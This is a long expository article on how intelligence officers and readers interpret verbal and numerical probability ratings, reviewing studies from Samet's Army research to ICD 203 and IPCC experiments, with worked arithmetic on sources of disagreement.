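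Both studies support Samet's view that the Army was asking for one judgment under two names. They also suggest that a single likelihood would leave out whether a report mattered, which officers cared about as well as whether it was true. A report of a minor road closure may be of little use even if it is almost certainly true, while a doubtful report of an armored division nearby needs immediate attention.

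In these studies, people rated actual messages, as officers do in the field. But ratings of truth and reliability can be closely related even when raters disagree about every message. One captain might rate a message true and its source reliable, while another, who also treats truth and reliability as the same thing, rates the message false and its source unreliable. The Army Research Institute's abstracts describe the structure of the ratings but include no figures for how closely the raters agreed.

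### Putting numbers on words

Samet cited four studies in which people translated verbal probability expressions into numbers: Lichtenstein and Newman (1967), Clinton Kelly and Peterson (1971), Johnson (1973), and Levine and Eldredge's *Effects of ancillary information upon photointerpreter performance* (1974). He wrote that all four had found large ranges and standard deviations, as he had, but he gave no figures. Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) reproduces a similar test, in which NATO officers assigned percentages to phrases.

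Judging from their titles, the four studies covered quite different material, including common phrases, current intelligence and the interpretation of photographs. So the disagreement among the 37 captains was probably not peculiar to the Army's grades. But without the studies' figures, we can't tell whether intelligence professionals disagreed less than other people, or whether some phrases produced less disagreement than others.

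Wark's 1964 survey gives figures for phrases both on their own and in sentences. Context barely increased agreement about "possibly". In a sentence that began "It is possible that", 56 percent of analysts were close to the most frequent answer of 50, compared with 53 percent for "possibly" on its own. Agreement about "we believe" rose more, from 55 percent on its own to 76 percent in a sentence of the form "We believe ... will not be".

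Wark concluded that the phrases meant nearly the same thing in and out of context, because the most frequent answers were within 10 points of each other. But many individuals may still have changed their answers, which is also the weakness in Samet's argument from unchanged averages.

One of Wark's sentences also shows how a survey about words can pick up disagreements about other things. According to the sentence, the North Koreans had shown marked respect for US power, and "we do not expect them to change ..." Wark then asked how likely North Korea was, given this, to continue its provocations against South Korea. The answers ranged from about 5 to 95 percent, and only 22 percent of analysts were close to the most frequent one. He admitted in a footnote that the question was a non sequitur. The sentence was about respect for the United States, so readers had to decide for themselves what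 it implied for South Korea, and they would still have had to do so if a percentage had replaced "do not expect."

Even when the event is clear, a wide range of answers doesn't necessarily mean that people define a word differently. *A review of human linguistic probability processing* (Wallsten and Budescu, 1995) describes later experiments that asked each person for the lowest and highest probability a phrase could convey. The typical range was about 10 percentage points wide for "almost certain" and more than 50 for "possible". Two people might both think that "possible" covers anything from 20 to 70 percent, but if they have to choose one number, one may say 30 and the other 60.

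The same thing could happen to one person on two different days. Samet's captains typically changed their answers by 19 points between sessions, and some of them may have been choosing different points within a range that hadn't changed. Wallsten and Budescu warned that when people translate a phrase twice, their answers alone can't show how much of the difference comes from vagueness and how much from error. The early studies would have been more informative if they had asked for a range as well as a number.

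### Agreement about relative confidence

Meeland and Rhyne (1967) avoided the problem of levels by asking only for comparisons. Participants used magnitude estimation to judge how much confidence they would place in reports with each of the 36 combinations of letter and digit. In this method, only the ratios between each person's numbers matter, so someone who trusts one report twice as much as another might give them 20 and 10, or 100 and 50.

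Samet reported very high correlations between different groups, including collectors, analysts and users of intelligence. On average, a source graded A received as much confidence as sources graded C, D and E put together. Each step down the accuracy scale reduced confidence by nearly the same proportion, whether from B1 to B2 or from B3 to B4.

This fits well with the captains' agreement on order and adds a little to it, because a ratio contains more information than a ranking. But the ratios can't be ratios of probabilities, because the captains' average probabilities for C, D and E add up to 1.11, and an A can't have a probability above 1. "Three times as much confidence" evidently doesn't mean "three times as likely", and an officer who had only these results would still not know whether a C was nearer to 40 or 80 percent.

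High correlations between groups can also hide a good deal of disagreement between individuals. If Meeland and Rhyne compared the groups' average answers, as seems likely, much of the individual variation would have canceled out. Suppose the answers of any two people have a correlation of only $r = .5$. The correlation between the averages of two groups of $n = 20$ would then be

$$\frac{nr}{1+(n-1)r} = \frac{20 \times .5}{1 + 19 \times .5} \approx .95.$$

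So the groups could agree almost perfectly while their members agreed only moderately. Samet's correlation of .89 is better evidence on this point, because he compared individual officers.

The Army's laboratory also found some agreement in how people ordered actual reports. Ringel and colleagues described an experiment in which intelligence students chose the four most important spot reports from about a dozen, then the next four, then another four. The students agreed significantly, which means only that they agreed more than chance would explain. If there were 12 reports, two students sorting at random would put a given report in the same group a third of the time, so even modest agreement could have been significant.

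Ringel and colleagues took this as a sign that probabilities might usefully replace the grades. That conclusion went well beyond the evidence. The students had judged importance, which is different from truth, as the road closure and the armored division show. They had also shown agreement only in how they ranked the items, not in the levels they assigned.

### Who started from numbers?

By 1969, the laboratory's branch in Germany was studying whether officers could directly estimate how likely a report was to be correct. The branch hypothesized that many intelligence staff already did something like this in their heads. Samet later recommended this kind of rating, but in 1975 he still described the research on numerical scales as preliminary.

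Samet cited two studies in support of such scales. In his own work from 1969, which he called successful, people used a numerical scale to rate reports by photointerpreters. He cited Kelly and Peterson's study as evidence that sophisticated analysts could accept a numerical scale. People in both studies seem to have started from numbers. But people can use a scale without difficulty, and even like it, while giving very different ratings to the same report, and Samet did not say how far apart the ratings in these studies were.

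Other experiments asked for the probability of an event, a different task from grading a report. In one that Ringel and colleagues described as still in progress, participants watched an enemy force build up over nine slides. They estimated the probabilities of different types of unit and committed to action when they felt sure enough. Participants made fewer errors when a computer kept a running count of the equipment sighted. The researchers listed speed, accuracy and confidence as planned measures, but not agreement between participants. The CIA was also working with probabilities by then. According to *Theorem for Prediction*, its Office of Current Intelligence designed a mathematical simulation of crisis analysis in the summer of 1967.

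Psychologists had meanwhile been testing numerical judgments on problems with a known answer. *Decision Theoretic Aids for Inference, Evaluation, and Decision Making* (Fischer, Edwards and Kelly, 1978) describes an experiment that Phillips and Edwards published in 1966. One bag held 60 red and 40 blue poker chips, and another held 40 red and 60 blue. The experimenters picked a bag at random and drew chips from it one at a time, putting each one back before drawing the next. Participants had to judge which bag the chips came from.

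Each red chip multiplies the odds in favor of the mostly red bag by $.60/.40 = 1.5$, and each blue chip divides them by 1.5. If 12 draws produce 8 red chips and 4 blue, the odds are $1.5^4 \approx 5.1$ to 1, a probability of about 84 percent. People usually adjusted their estimates in the right direction but left them too close to even. Fischer and colleagues reported that many later experiments found the same thing.

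These participants had the same evidence, no ambiguous words to interpret and a correct answer to aim for, yet their probabilities were still inaccurate. Their errors raise doubts about calibration but don't show whether they agreed with one another. An informant's report is also harder to assess than a handful of poker chips, because officers must decide for themselves how much each piece of evidence should count.

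Several of these studies had people use numbers from the start, but their published summaries describe how usable, acceptable or accurate the numbers were, not how well raters agreed. The best early evidence on whether two officers would rate the same report alike is still Baker and Mace's 49 percent, which came from officers using the old grades.

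## Which disagreements can a number remove, and which does it leave?

Baker and Mace's officers probably differed from the school partly over the labels and partly over the reports themselves. To see how much numbers would help with such a mixture, it is useful to follow a rating all the way to its reader. Suppose several officers evaluate the same informant's report, and each sends a rating to a different commander, who then says how likely the report is to be true. The commanders' figures may differ for five reasons:

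- The commanders may interpret the same word differently.
- The officers may hold different beliefs about the report.
- Officers with the same belief may use the scale differently, for example by rounding, avoiding the extremes or writing 50 to mean "I don't know".
- People may take the rating to refer to different things, such as the source's record or the coming attack.
- The same person may answer differently on another day.

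If the officers write numbers, most of the disagreement over interpretation disappears. The other four causes remain, and numbers can make them more noticeable.

### Taking away the word

Wallsten and Budescu describe a 1988 experiment that isolates the effect of words fairly well. Participants looked at spinners (wheels of chance with two or more sectors) and described the probability of an outcome in either words or numbers. People judge such displays very accurately, so the participants had little to disagree about except how to express what they saw. Twenty of them used 111 different phrases for 11 probabilities. On average, a person also applied a given phrase to a wider range of spinners than a given number.

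Wallsten and Budescu cite two other studies in which people treated numbers, too, as slightly vague and interpreted them differently depending on the context. A commander who reads "70 percent" might take it to mean "somewhere around 70". Another might lower it to 60 because the officer is usually overconfident. The second commander understands what the officer meant but doesn't believe the number.

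### Different beliefs

People can disagree widely even when the question is precise and the answers are numbers. In October 2005, researchers asked public health experts and technology experts how likely the H5N1 bird flu virus was to become able to spread efficiently between people within three years. They defined this as being able to spread through at least two generations of human cases, so everyone was judging the same event. According to *Communicating Uncertainty* in Issues in Science and Technology, the public health experts generally answered around 10 percent, but a minority of them and the technology experts gave higher figures. The technology experts may have noticed how worried the public health experts were and assumed the probability was high. But the experts expected about 15 percent of patients to die, so even a 10 percent chance was worrying.

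Such differences can last. In *Probability aggregation in time-series* (2014), 2,365 forecasters gave probabilities, to two decimal places, for 166 geopolitical events. They knew their answers would be scored with a squared-error rule, which rewards honesty. Some still disagreed strongly just before a question closed, when most of the relevant news was presumably out.

Disagreement of this kind isn't always a fault. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a researcher who tosses a fair coin twice and asks for the probability of two heads. A forecaster who has seen neither toss should say 50 percent for each toss, and so 25 percent for both. One who has seen the first toss should say 50 percent if it was heads and 0 if it was tails. The two always disagree though neither has made a mistake, and making them agree could discard what one of them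 knows. A third forecaster, who has looked at an unrelated toss by mistake, also says 50 or 0. These answers vary just as much but have nothing to do with the result, and the paper calls this kind of variation noise.

In *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014), Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar argued that differences in what forecasters know often matter more than measurement noise. The 2021 study, which used data from four years of forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community, found that training, teamwork and tracking talented forecasters improved accuracy mainly by reducing noise. Both can be true, because noise could be the smaller part of the disagreement and still be the easiest part to reduce. Officers who read the same report should differ less in what they know than forecasters at many institutions, although one officer may remember the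 informant from an earlier posting.

### From a belief to a figure

An officer who has formed a belief still has to choose a number for it. Two officers may both be nearly certain that a report is true, but one writes 99 percent and the other writes 90 percent because he never goes higher. Taken literally, these ratings mean that the first officer expects one such report in a hundred to be false and the second expects one in ten.

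Open-ended questions about probability sometimes produce too many 50s. In *What Number is “Fifty‐Fifty”?*, Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002) attributed the excess to the phrase "fifty-fifty", which people use to say that they don't know. Showing people an explicit numerical scale reduced the number of 50s. If a commander thinks there is a 5 percent chance of an attack and an intelligence officer writes 50 to mean "no idea", the commander may start preparing for battle.

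The Admiralty Code uses a 6 for information whose truth cannot be judged, but a plain probability scale has no equivalent. Samet disliked the 6, and the F for sources, because they made it easy for analysts to avoid a difficult evaluation. If a new scale drops them, though, some officers will probably avoid the evaluation by writing 50, and readers won't be able to distinguish that from a real estimate of 50%. Wallsten and Budescu describe an experiment with factual questions in which people used the middle number more often than the middle phrase. They suggest that people with only a vague opinion choose 50 because it is equally defensible whatever the answer turns out to be.

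A person's belief is hard to separate from their use of the scale, because only the number is visible. The people in the poker chip experiment who gave odds too close to even may have underestimated the evidence, or they may have been reluctant to write a high number. Satopää and colleagues don't try to separate the two in their 2021 model, where "noise" includes failures of memory and inference as well as difficulty turning a vague hunch into a probability.

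Beliefs and habits can also change over time. When Samet's captains translated grades into numbers twice, two weeks apart, their answers typically shifted by about 19 points. Officers who rate actual reports in numbers may also change their judgments, but the number in the file will still reflect only what they thought on the day they gave it.

### A percentage of what?

For *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (2005), Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues asked 750 people in five cities in 2002 what that forecast meant. The choices were that it would rain in 30 percent of the region, for 30 percent of the time, or on 30 percent of days like tomorrow. Meteorologists mean the last of these. About two-thirds of respondents in New York chose it, but only between a fifth and a third did in Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens, where the most common answer was 30 percent of the time. Some people in New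 York and Berlin thought that three out of ten meteorologists expected rain. In 2020, still only a fifth of German respondents understood such a forecast, according to Research in Germany's *How well do Germans understand weather risks* (2020).

These people had no vague word like "probably" to misread, but they still disagreed about what the 30 percent referred to. The disagreement hardly affected their plans. On average, those who chose "days" would take an umbrella when the chance of rain reached 56 percent, compared with 54 percent for "time" and 51 percent for "region".

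The confusion could matter more in intelligence. Suppose a report says that two battalions will attack a camp at dawn. An officer might think there is a 40 percent chance that this is true in every detail, but a 75 percent chance that the enemy will attack the camp at some point tomorrow. Two officers who both believe this could still write different numbers, one 40 and the other 75. Wallsten and Budescu also point out that a vague event limits how precise its probability can be. It makes little sense to give a 70 percent chance of a warm noon without saying how warm it has to be.

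An especially misleading confusion is between the reliability of the source and the probability of the event. Suppose a source reports correctly 80 percent of the time, whether or not an attack is coming. This source will warn of 80 percent of attacks, but will also give a false warning on 20 percent of quiet days. If the enemy attacks on 10 days out of 100, the source will give 8 correct warnings and 18 false ones. The probability of an attack after a warning is therefore

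$$\frac{.80 \times .10}{.80 \times .10 + .20 \times .90} = \frac{.08}{.26} \approx .31.$$

If the enemy attacks on half of all days, the source will give 40 correct warnings and 10 false ones, so the probability that a warning is correct is .80.

Two officers can both take "usually reliable" to mean 80 percent and still disagree about the probability of the attack because they assume different base rates. One thinks attacks are rare and gives it 31 percent, while the other thinks they are as likely as not and gives it 80. A colleague who also thinks attacks are rare might still write 80 because he thought the question was about the source.

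The Army defined reliability as how often a source's past reports had turned out to be true, but a source can score well on this definition even if most of its warnings are false. In the example with rare attacks, the source gives an all-clear on the 74 days without a warning, and 72 of those all-clears are correct. Together with the 8 correct warnings, that makes 80 true reports out of 100, which matches the grade. But 18 of the 26 warnings are false, so a commander who receives a warning has a report that is probably false. Samet suggested that the Army might keep separate reliability scores for different categories of information from the same source. That would help if warnings and all-clears counted as separate categories.

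Another approach is to have analysts judge only how well each piece of evidence fits an attack, then combine their judgments with a formula. CIA's *Bayes Theorem for Analysis* describes this method and cites research suggesting that people are better at appraising a single piece of evidence than at drawing conclusions from all of it. But analysts would still have to choose a starting base rate, and they could disagree about that too.

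### Adding up the disagreement

The spread of the commanders' figures can be written as a sum. If the five causes are independent, so that knowing the effect of one doesn't help to predict the effect of another, their variances (the squares of their standard deviations) add up:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{total}} = \sigma^2_{\text{interpretation}} + \sigma^2_{\text{belief}} + \sigma^2_{\text{scale}} + \sigma^2_{\text{reference}} + \sigma^2_{\text{occasion}}$$

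Here is an example with invented figures. Suppose the standard deviation is .14 for interpretation, .12 for belief and .05 for use of the scale. Suppose also that everyone has the same event in mind, and that those three figures already include any changes from day to day. If the officers use words, the standard deviation of the commanders' figures is

$$\sqrt{.14^2 + .12^2 + .05^2} = \sqrt{.0365} \approx .19.$$

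If the officers send numbers and the commanders take them at face value, interpretation drops out:

$$\sqrt{.12^2 + .05^2} = \sqrt{.0169} = .13.$$

Using numbers removes the largest cause of disagreement and more than half of the variance, but it shrinks the spread by only about a third. The typical gap between two commanders falls from 27 points to 18. Most of the remaining disagreement is a difference in belief, so getting every officer to use the scale in the same way would then reduce the standard deviation only from .13 to .12.

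The psychologist Daniel Kahneman applies similar arithmetic to accuracy in Behavioral Scientist's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*. Mean squared error equals the square of the bias (the average error) plus the square of the noise. If the officers' estimates in the example were also .10 too high on average, switching to numbers would reduce the typical error by only about a quarter, from about .22 to .16, because the bias would stay the same.

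The example assumes that officers believe the same things whether they answer in words or in numbers. In the 1980s, the researcher Zimmer argued that they might not. He said people normally reason about uncertainty in words, so having to give numbers takes more mental effort and leaves them more open to bias. His experiments seemed to support this. But when Wallsten, Budescu and their colleagues ran similar tests with richer vocabularies and closely matched numerical versions, people's judgments were about equally good in words and in numbers.

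Independence is a more doubtful assumption. Wallsten and Budescu cite two studies in which people who received a verbal forecast generally took it to mean something closer to 50 percent than the forecaster had intended. If this happens to the commanders, the figures of confident and doubtful officers will both move toward the middle, and misinterpretation will partly cancel the differences in belief. Suppose the correlation between the two effects is −.5. The standard deviation with words is then

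$$\sqrt{.0365 - 2 \times .5 \times .14 \times .12} = \sqrt{.0197} \approx .14,$$

and numbers reduce it only to .13. The commanders would agree almost as well with words, but only because the words had blurred what the officers thought.

### How a shared word hides a dispute

Words can even hide a disagreement completely. Suppose two officers put the probability of a report at .60 and .75, and both write "probable". They seem to agree, and a commander who takes "probable" to mean .75 will read both ratings as .75. If they write numbers instead, the 15-point difference is visible. A service that switched from words to numbers might therefore think its officers had started to disagree, although their judgments had not changed.

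Statistics on agreement can mislead in the same way. Suppose analysts' probabilities for an event follow a bell curve around 70 percent, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points. If they use NATO's five likelihood bands, two randomly chosen analysts will pick the same band about 56 percent of the time, because "likely" covers 60 to 90 percent. If they write whole percentages, they will match about 2 percent of the time. A fair comparison would sort the numbers into the same bands before counting matches, or measure the gaps between the probabilities in both cases.

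Hiding a difference is sometimes harmless. Few officers could defend .72 against .75, and arguing about it would waste their time. But if a commander evacuates a camp only when the probability of an attack is above 70 percent, the difference between .60 and .75 decides whether people stay there. Issues in Science and Technology also points out, in discussing Kent's "serious possibility", that leaders might act differently depending on how much they think the analysts agree. Leaders couldn't tell from the agreed wording how far apart the Board's members were.

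### Do the early studies show that numbers don't help?

The captains in 1975 gave widely different probabilities for grades such as "fairly reliable", and other researchers found the same with other phrases. These studies show disagreement about what the words mean, so they don't establish that a numerical rating scale would be pointless.

This conclusion is partly right. The captains had to use a probability scale, and they would probably bring the same habits to a numerical rating scheme. Some would round, some would write 50 when they didn't know, and some would change their answers from one week to the next. These studies provide no evidence that officers who start from numbers will agree closely.

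In a translation study, the numbers measure how people interpret the words. If 37 people were each asked to cut a "fairly long" piece of string, the measured lengths would vary a great deal because the phrase is vague, not because the ruler is inaccurate. The wide range of numbers given for "fairly reliable" is likewise evidence that the phrase is vague, which is a reason to replace it with a number.

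It is harder to say how much of the range would disappear. Samet's standard deviation for "possibly true" was .14, but this includes differences in how the captains used the scale and in what they assumed about base rates. Such assumptions can matter a lot. In an experiment that Wallsten and Budescu describe, weather forecasters took "chance" to mean 39 percent on average when it referred to a twisted ankle being sprained rather than broken, but 18 percent when it referred to a life-threatening reaction to a flu shot. If use of the scale contributed .05 to Samet's figure and base rates contributed nothing, interpretation would account for about .13. If base rates also contributed .10, interpretation would account for about .08. His data can't show which is closer to the truth.

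Translation studies also leave out what officers believe about real reports. A trial with real reports might therefore find a wider spread with numbers than Samet found with words, even if the numbers had helped. Suppose a report is so difficult that officers' beliefs about it have a standard deviation of .20, with the other figures as in the earlier example. The total would be about .21 if the officers rated the report in numbers and about .25 if they rated it in words. The .25, rather than Samet's .14, is the right comparison for the .21.

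The early studies are no better evidence for the opposite view, that numbers will make raters agree. Samet was confident in numbers where readers were concerned, but he had doubts about raters, whose numbers depend on their beliefs and how they use the scale.

A direct test would give the same reports to two groups of officers, have one group answer in words and the other in numbers, and compare the probabilities that readers took from each group's answers. The experimenter would have to tell everyone which event to judge and what its base rate was, and repeat the test later to see how much the answers changed. The spinner experiment included part of this design, but its participants could see the correct probability, which intelligence officers almost never can.

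## Do readers agree more when they are given numbers?

The people in the spinner experiment chose phrases and numbers for probabilities they could see. Since 2009, researchers have run several larger experiments on how people interpret someone else's rating. Participants read a sentence containing a phrase such as "likely", a range of percentages, or both, and then say what probability they think the writer had in mind. Their answers are closer to the intended meaning when the sentence includes the range, but many still get it wrong.

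### Official word lists

Intelligence services have mostly kept their phrases and, like Kent with his table, attached percentages to them in an official list. The US list is in ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence whose usual short name is ICD 203. Analysts in all the US agencies who state a likelihood must use one of its two sets of phrases:

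| First set | Second set | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

Analysts who mix the two sets of terms must add a note that the terms mean the same thing. They also may not state an event's likelihood and their own confidence level in the same sentence, so they cannot write "we have high confidence that an attack is likely."

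Neighboring ranges share an endpoint, so an analyst who puts the chance at exactly 20 percent could write either "very unlikely" or "unlikely". Allies also use different lists, which is a more serious problem. An 85 percent chance is "very likely" on the US list but only "likely" on NATO's. Ho, Budescu and colleagues compared the US list with that of Britain's Defence Intelligence and found different ranges for every phrase (*Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, 2015).

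### Climate reports

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science, has a similar list. On it, "likely" means more than 66 percent and "very likely" more than 90. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, gave 223 people at the University of Illinois 13 sentences based on the 2007 report. For each sentence, participants gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability the authors intended. One group saw only the sentences, and another could also open the IPCC's list with a click. The other two groups saw a range beside each phrase. One of these groups saw the IPCC's ranges, and the other saw narrower ones.

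When the sentences gave no numerical ranges, 53 percent of readers' best estimates fell outside the IPCC's definitions, compared with 41 percent when the ranges were included. The median estimate without ranges was 33 percent for both "very unlikely" and "unlikely". With ranges, it was 17 percent for "very unlikely" and 24 percent for "unlikely".

Some of the sentences were hard to follow, which may have made the readers look worse. In one, it was "very unlikely" that heat waves "will not continue to become more frequent". A reader who missed the second negative would have given a high number for a phrase that means less than 10 percent.

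*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarizes a much larger replication in 24 countries and 17 languages, with almost 11,000 responses. One group could consult the IPCC's list of definitions, and the other saw the numerical range beside every phrase. With the range beside the phrase, the share of estimates inside the IPCC's definition rose from 16 to 32 percent for "very unlikely", from 37 to 43 for "unlikely", from 38 to 48 for "likely" and from 19 to 37 for "very likely". Readers of different languages also interpreted the phrases more similarly, which is encouraging for an alliance like NATO.

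Still, most estimates were outside the range even when the sentence included it. The vagueness of the phrase can't explain why someone who reads "very likely (greater than 90%)" answers 75. Some participants probably skipped over the brackets. Others may have given their own opinion of the climate instead of the one in the sentence, like the commander who lowers an officer's 70 percent to 60. Ho and colleagues cite earlier work in which people interpreted climate statements differently depending on their ideology and political affiliation.

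### Intelligence reports

In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) ran a similar test with ICD 203. They recruited 924 members of the public, about half of them Australian, and showed each person eight sentences from US intelligence reports. A control group saw only the sentences. The other groups could also see the official range for each probability phrase, in a table that opened with a click, in a small box that appeared when the mouse moved over the phrase, or in brackets after the phrase.

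The main score is the overlap between a reader's range and the official one, divided by the total span the two ranges cover. For example, ICD 203 defines "likely" as 55 to 80 percent. If a reader takes it to mean 60 to 75, the overlap is 15 points and the span is 25, so the score is 60 percent. This score is harsh, because the reader's range lies entirely inside the official one.

Two Canadian defense researchers, Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, therefore reanalyzed the data with a more lenient score, the share of the reader's range that falls inside the official range. The same reader would get 100 percent. These were the average results:

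| Format | Overlap, original score | Overlap, lenient score | Best estimates inside the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase alone | 32% | 51% | 59% |
| Table on request | 39% | 60% | 64% |
| Box on request | 40% | 60% | 65% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% | 82% |

The brackets helped much more than the table on every measure. The scores measure agreement with the official list, which isn't quite the same as agreement among readers. Two people who both take "likely" to mean 90 percent agree with each other, but both count as wrong. But best estimates in the brackets group were also closer to one another, especially for "very unlikely" and "very likely".

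These readers did far better than the IPCC's, even though ICD 203's ranges were no easier to hit by chance. Random answers would fall within the ICD 203 ranges for the four phrases about 20 percent of the time, compared with about 22 percent for the IPCC's. One likely reason is that ICD 203 is closer to ordinary usage. In the studies that *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* reviews, people took "very likely" to mean 84 percent on average, which is within ICD 203's range of 80 to 95 percent but below the IPCC's minimum of 90. The IPCC also states only one end of each range. Wintle and colleagues cite an experiment in which people gave answers farther from the middle of the scale when "likely" came with "66–100%" than with ">66%".

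### Why the list goes unused

Only 47 percent of the people who could open Wintle and colleagues' table did so, and they opened it for an average of two of the eight sentences. About as many reported using the pop-up box, but they used it more often, for an average of 4.5 sentences.

This could explain nearly all of the difference between a separate list and brackets. Suppose that seeing the range raises a reader's overlap from 32 percent, the control group's score, to 66 percent, the brackets group's score. People who look up two sentences in eight should then average

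$$32 + \frac{2}{8}(66 - 32) \approx 41,$$

and people who look up 4.5 should average about 51. The actual averages for those who used the table and the box were 44 and 49. The list seems to work about as well as brackets at the moment someone is reading it. But the people who bothered to look may have been more careful readers anyway, so this is only a rough check.

A second experiment suggests that looking at NATO's list isn't always enough. In Mandel and Irwin's *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (2021), everyone saw the list before reading a forecast, and about half chose to look at it again before answering. When the forecast contained only a phrase, those who looked again did better than those who didn't, but still worse than people whose forecast gave the range in the sentence itself.

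The percentages on the list didn't help much either. Some participants saw the phrases in order but without numbers, and their best estimates agreed with NATO's ranges about as well as those of participants who saw the full list. The full list did improve agreement on the lowest and highest values.

### Words, numbers or both

Mandel and Irwin's experiment is especially useful because it also tested a numerical range without a verbal phrase. The 1,202 participants, from Canada and the United States, read a scenario involving 1,000 displaced civilians, in which an analyst forecast either that half would survive or that half would die. The analyst called this outcome "likely" or "unlikely", gave the corresponding NATO range instead, or gave both.

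Best estimates fell inside the range 40 percent of the time with the phrase, 69 percent with both, and 69 percent with the range alone. So the word added nothing once the range was there. This is how the formats compare across four studies, by the share of best estimates inside the official range. The figures for the US climate survey, which Budescu and two colleagues published in 2012, come from Wintle and colleagues:

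| Study | Phrase alone | Phrase and separate list | Phrase with range | Range alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US climate survey | 21% | 19% | 30% | not tested |
| 24 countries (Budescu) | not tested | 27% | 40% | not tested |
| ICD 203 (Wintle and colleagues) | 59% | 64% | 82% | not tested |
| NATO (Mandel and Irwin) | not tested | 40% | 69% | 69% |

Compared with a separate list, a range in the sentence brought between 11 and 29 more estimates in every hundred inside the official definition.

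The largest gain was in the NATO experiment, but it may be somewhat inflated. When participants saw only a phrase, the median readings of "likely" and "unlikely" were both close to 50 percent, and 23 percent of participants answered exactly 50. Mandel and Irwin suggest that some people can't easily turn a phrase into a number. The wording of the forecast may also have contributed. It said that half of the civilians would survive or die, so participants who confused that share with the probability of the forecast would also have answered 50. People misunderstood what the 30 percent chance of rain referred to in a similar way. Participants who saw "60% - 90%" were reminded which percentage the question was about. The advantage of ranges remained when Mandel and Irwin left out everyone who had answered about 50, so this confusion can't fully explain it.

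Adding a phrase to a number can even do harm. Mandel and Irwin cite an experiment on the side effects of a cancer treatment, in which people overestimated the risk more, and differed more from one another, when they read "common" with "up to 1 in 10" than when they read only the number. The order of the phrase and the number may matter too. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes an experiment in which people who read "unlikely [20% chance]" tended to pick outcomes at or beyond the end of the possible range. When the number came first, as in "20% chance [unlikely]", answers fell about evenly above and below the correct one.

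### Fitting the list to its readers

Another way to raise the scores is to change the official ranges to match how people already use the phrases. Ho and colleagues asked 34 Canadian intelligence analysts to rate how well each of 11 probabilities, from 0 to 100 percent, fitted each of eight phrases. The researchers averaged the ratings to get a curve for each phrase and put the boundary between neighboring phrases where their curves crossed. They then checked the new ranges against the readings of 27 British analysts. On average, 79 percent of the readings were inside the new ranges, compared with 53 percent for the US list and 56 percent for the British one.

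All three comparisons used the same readings from the British analysts and changed only the boundaries, so the result doesn't mean that these analysts agreed with one another more than before. The number that best fitted "likely" had a standard deviation of 20 points among the British analysts and 25 among the Canadians. For "remote chance", the standard deviation was above 30 points in both groups.

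A list that better fits how people already use the terms is easier to follow and avoids definitions that hardly anyone shares. The Canadians' best-fitting number for "remote chance" averaged 23 percent, while ICD 203 defines "remote" as 1 to 5 percent.

### Shades and lines

Intelligence services have resisted numbers, so Dhami, Witt and De Werd (2025) tried pictures instead in *Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis*. They showed 62 Dutch analysts and officer cadets three charts of people with possible links to an insurgent group. In one chart, each link was labelled with a phrase such as "highly likely". In the others, the links varied in darkness or thickness. Participants estimated the chance that each person belonged to the group.

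The pictures didn't clearly help readers agree. The gap between the highest and lowest estimates of the same item averaged 64 percentage points for phrases, 56 for darkness and 53 for thickness, and the differences between formats were not significant. One odd answer can greatly widen such a gap, but the participants plainly didn't share a scale, and 19 percent even took a darker link to mean a lower probability.

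Four of the links appeared twice on each chart. Participants gave both copies the same estimate 84 percent of the time for phrases, 63 percent for darkness and 54 percent for thickness. The Dutch participants could see both copies on one page, whereas Samet's captains had waited two weeks between estimates. This makes it hard to compare the apparently much better consistency for phrases with the captains' 19-point shifts.

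Dhami and colleagues' results are a reason to doubt that pictures work well, and further evidence that phrases alone work badly. But the researchers didn't let participants see an official list, and they didn't test numbers, so the results don't show how pictures or phrases compare with percentages.

### What a number leaves open

In the table above, "range alone" means a range such as 60 to 90 percent. None of those four studies tested a single figure, which could be clearer than a range but is also ambiguous. Mandel and Irwin, like Ho and colleagues, point out that a reader may take "70 percent" to mean exactly, at least, at most or roughly 70 percent. Under a rule to evacuate above 70 percent, a commander who reads the figure as a minimum will probably evacuate, and one who reads it as a maximum won't. An analyst can prevent this by writing "about 70 percent" or "at least 70 percent".

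A range makes its limits explicit, but readers can still disagree within them. One reader can take "likely (55–80%)" to mean 57 percent and another 78, and both count as correct. If readers' estimates are spread evenly over those 25 points, their standard deviation is $25/\sqrt{12} \approx 7$ points, and the typical gap between two readers is about 10. Mandel and Irwin cite research in which readers' worldviews affected how they interpreted a range. Adding a best estimate to the two limits reduced the differences.

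Readers may also mistake what the range describes. In "it is likely (55–80%) that they will attack next week", the range in brackets defines the word "likely". A commander could easily think that the analyst had estimated the probability of this particular attack at 55 to 80 percent. The analyst might have had 75 to 85 percent in mind, which spans two of ICD 203's categories. In their reanalysis, Mandel and Irwin suggest dropping the verbal phrase so that the range can be the analyst's own.

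Readers notice when a range is narrower. In the 2009 climate experiment, people who saw the IPCC's full range took "very likely" to cover 23 percentage points, while those who saw a narrower range took it to cover 11. A narrower range is an improvement only if the writer has grounds for it.

### How much of the disagreement goes away?

The arithmetic in the previous section assumed that commanders take a number at face value, which would remove differences of interpretation, but many participants in these experiments didn't take numbers at face value. In the NATO experiment, people's best estimates were on average 21 points from the middle of the official range when they saw only a phrase, and 15 points away when they saw only the range. NATO's range for each phrase is 30 points wide, so its edges are 15 points from the middle. If everyone had stayed inside the range and spread out evenly,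 the average distance would have been 7.5 points.

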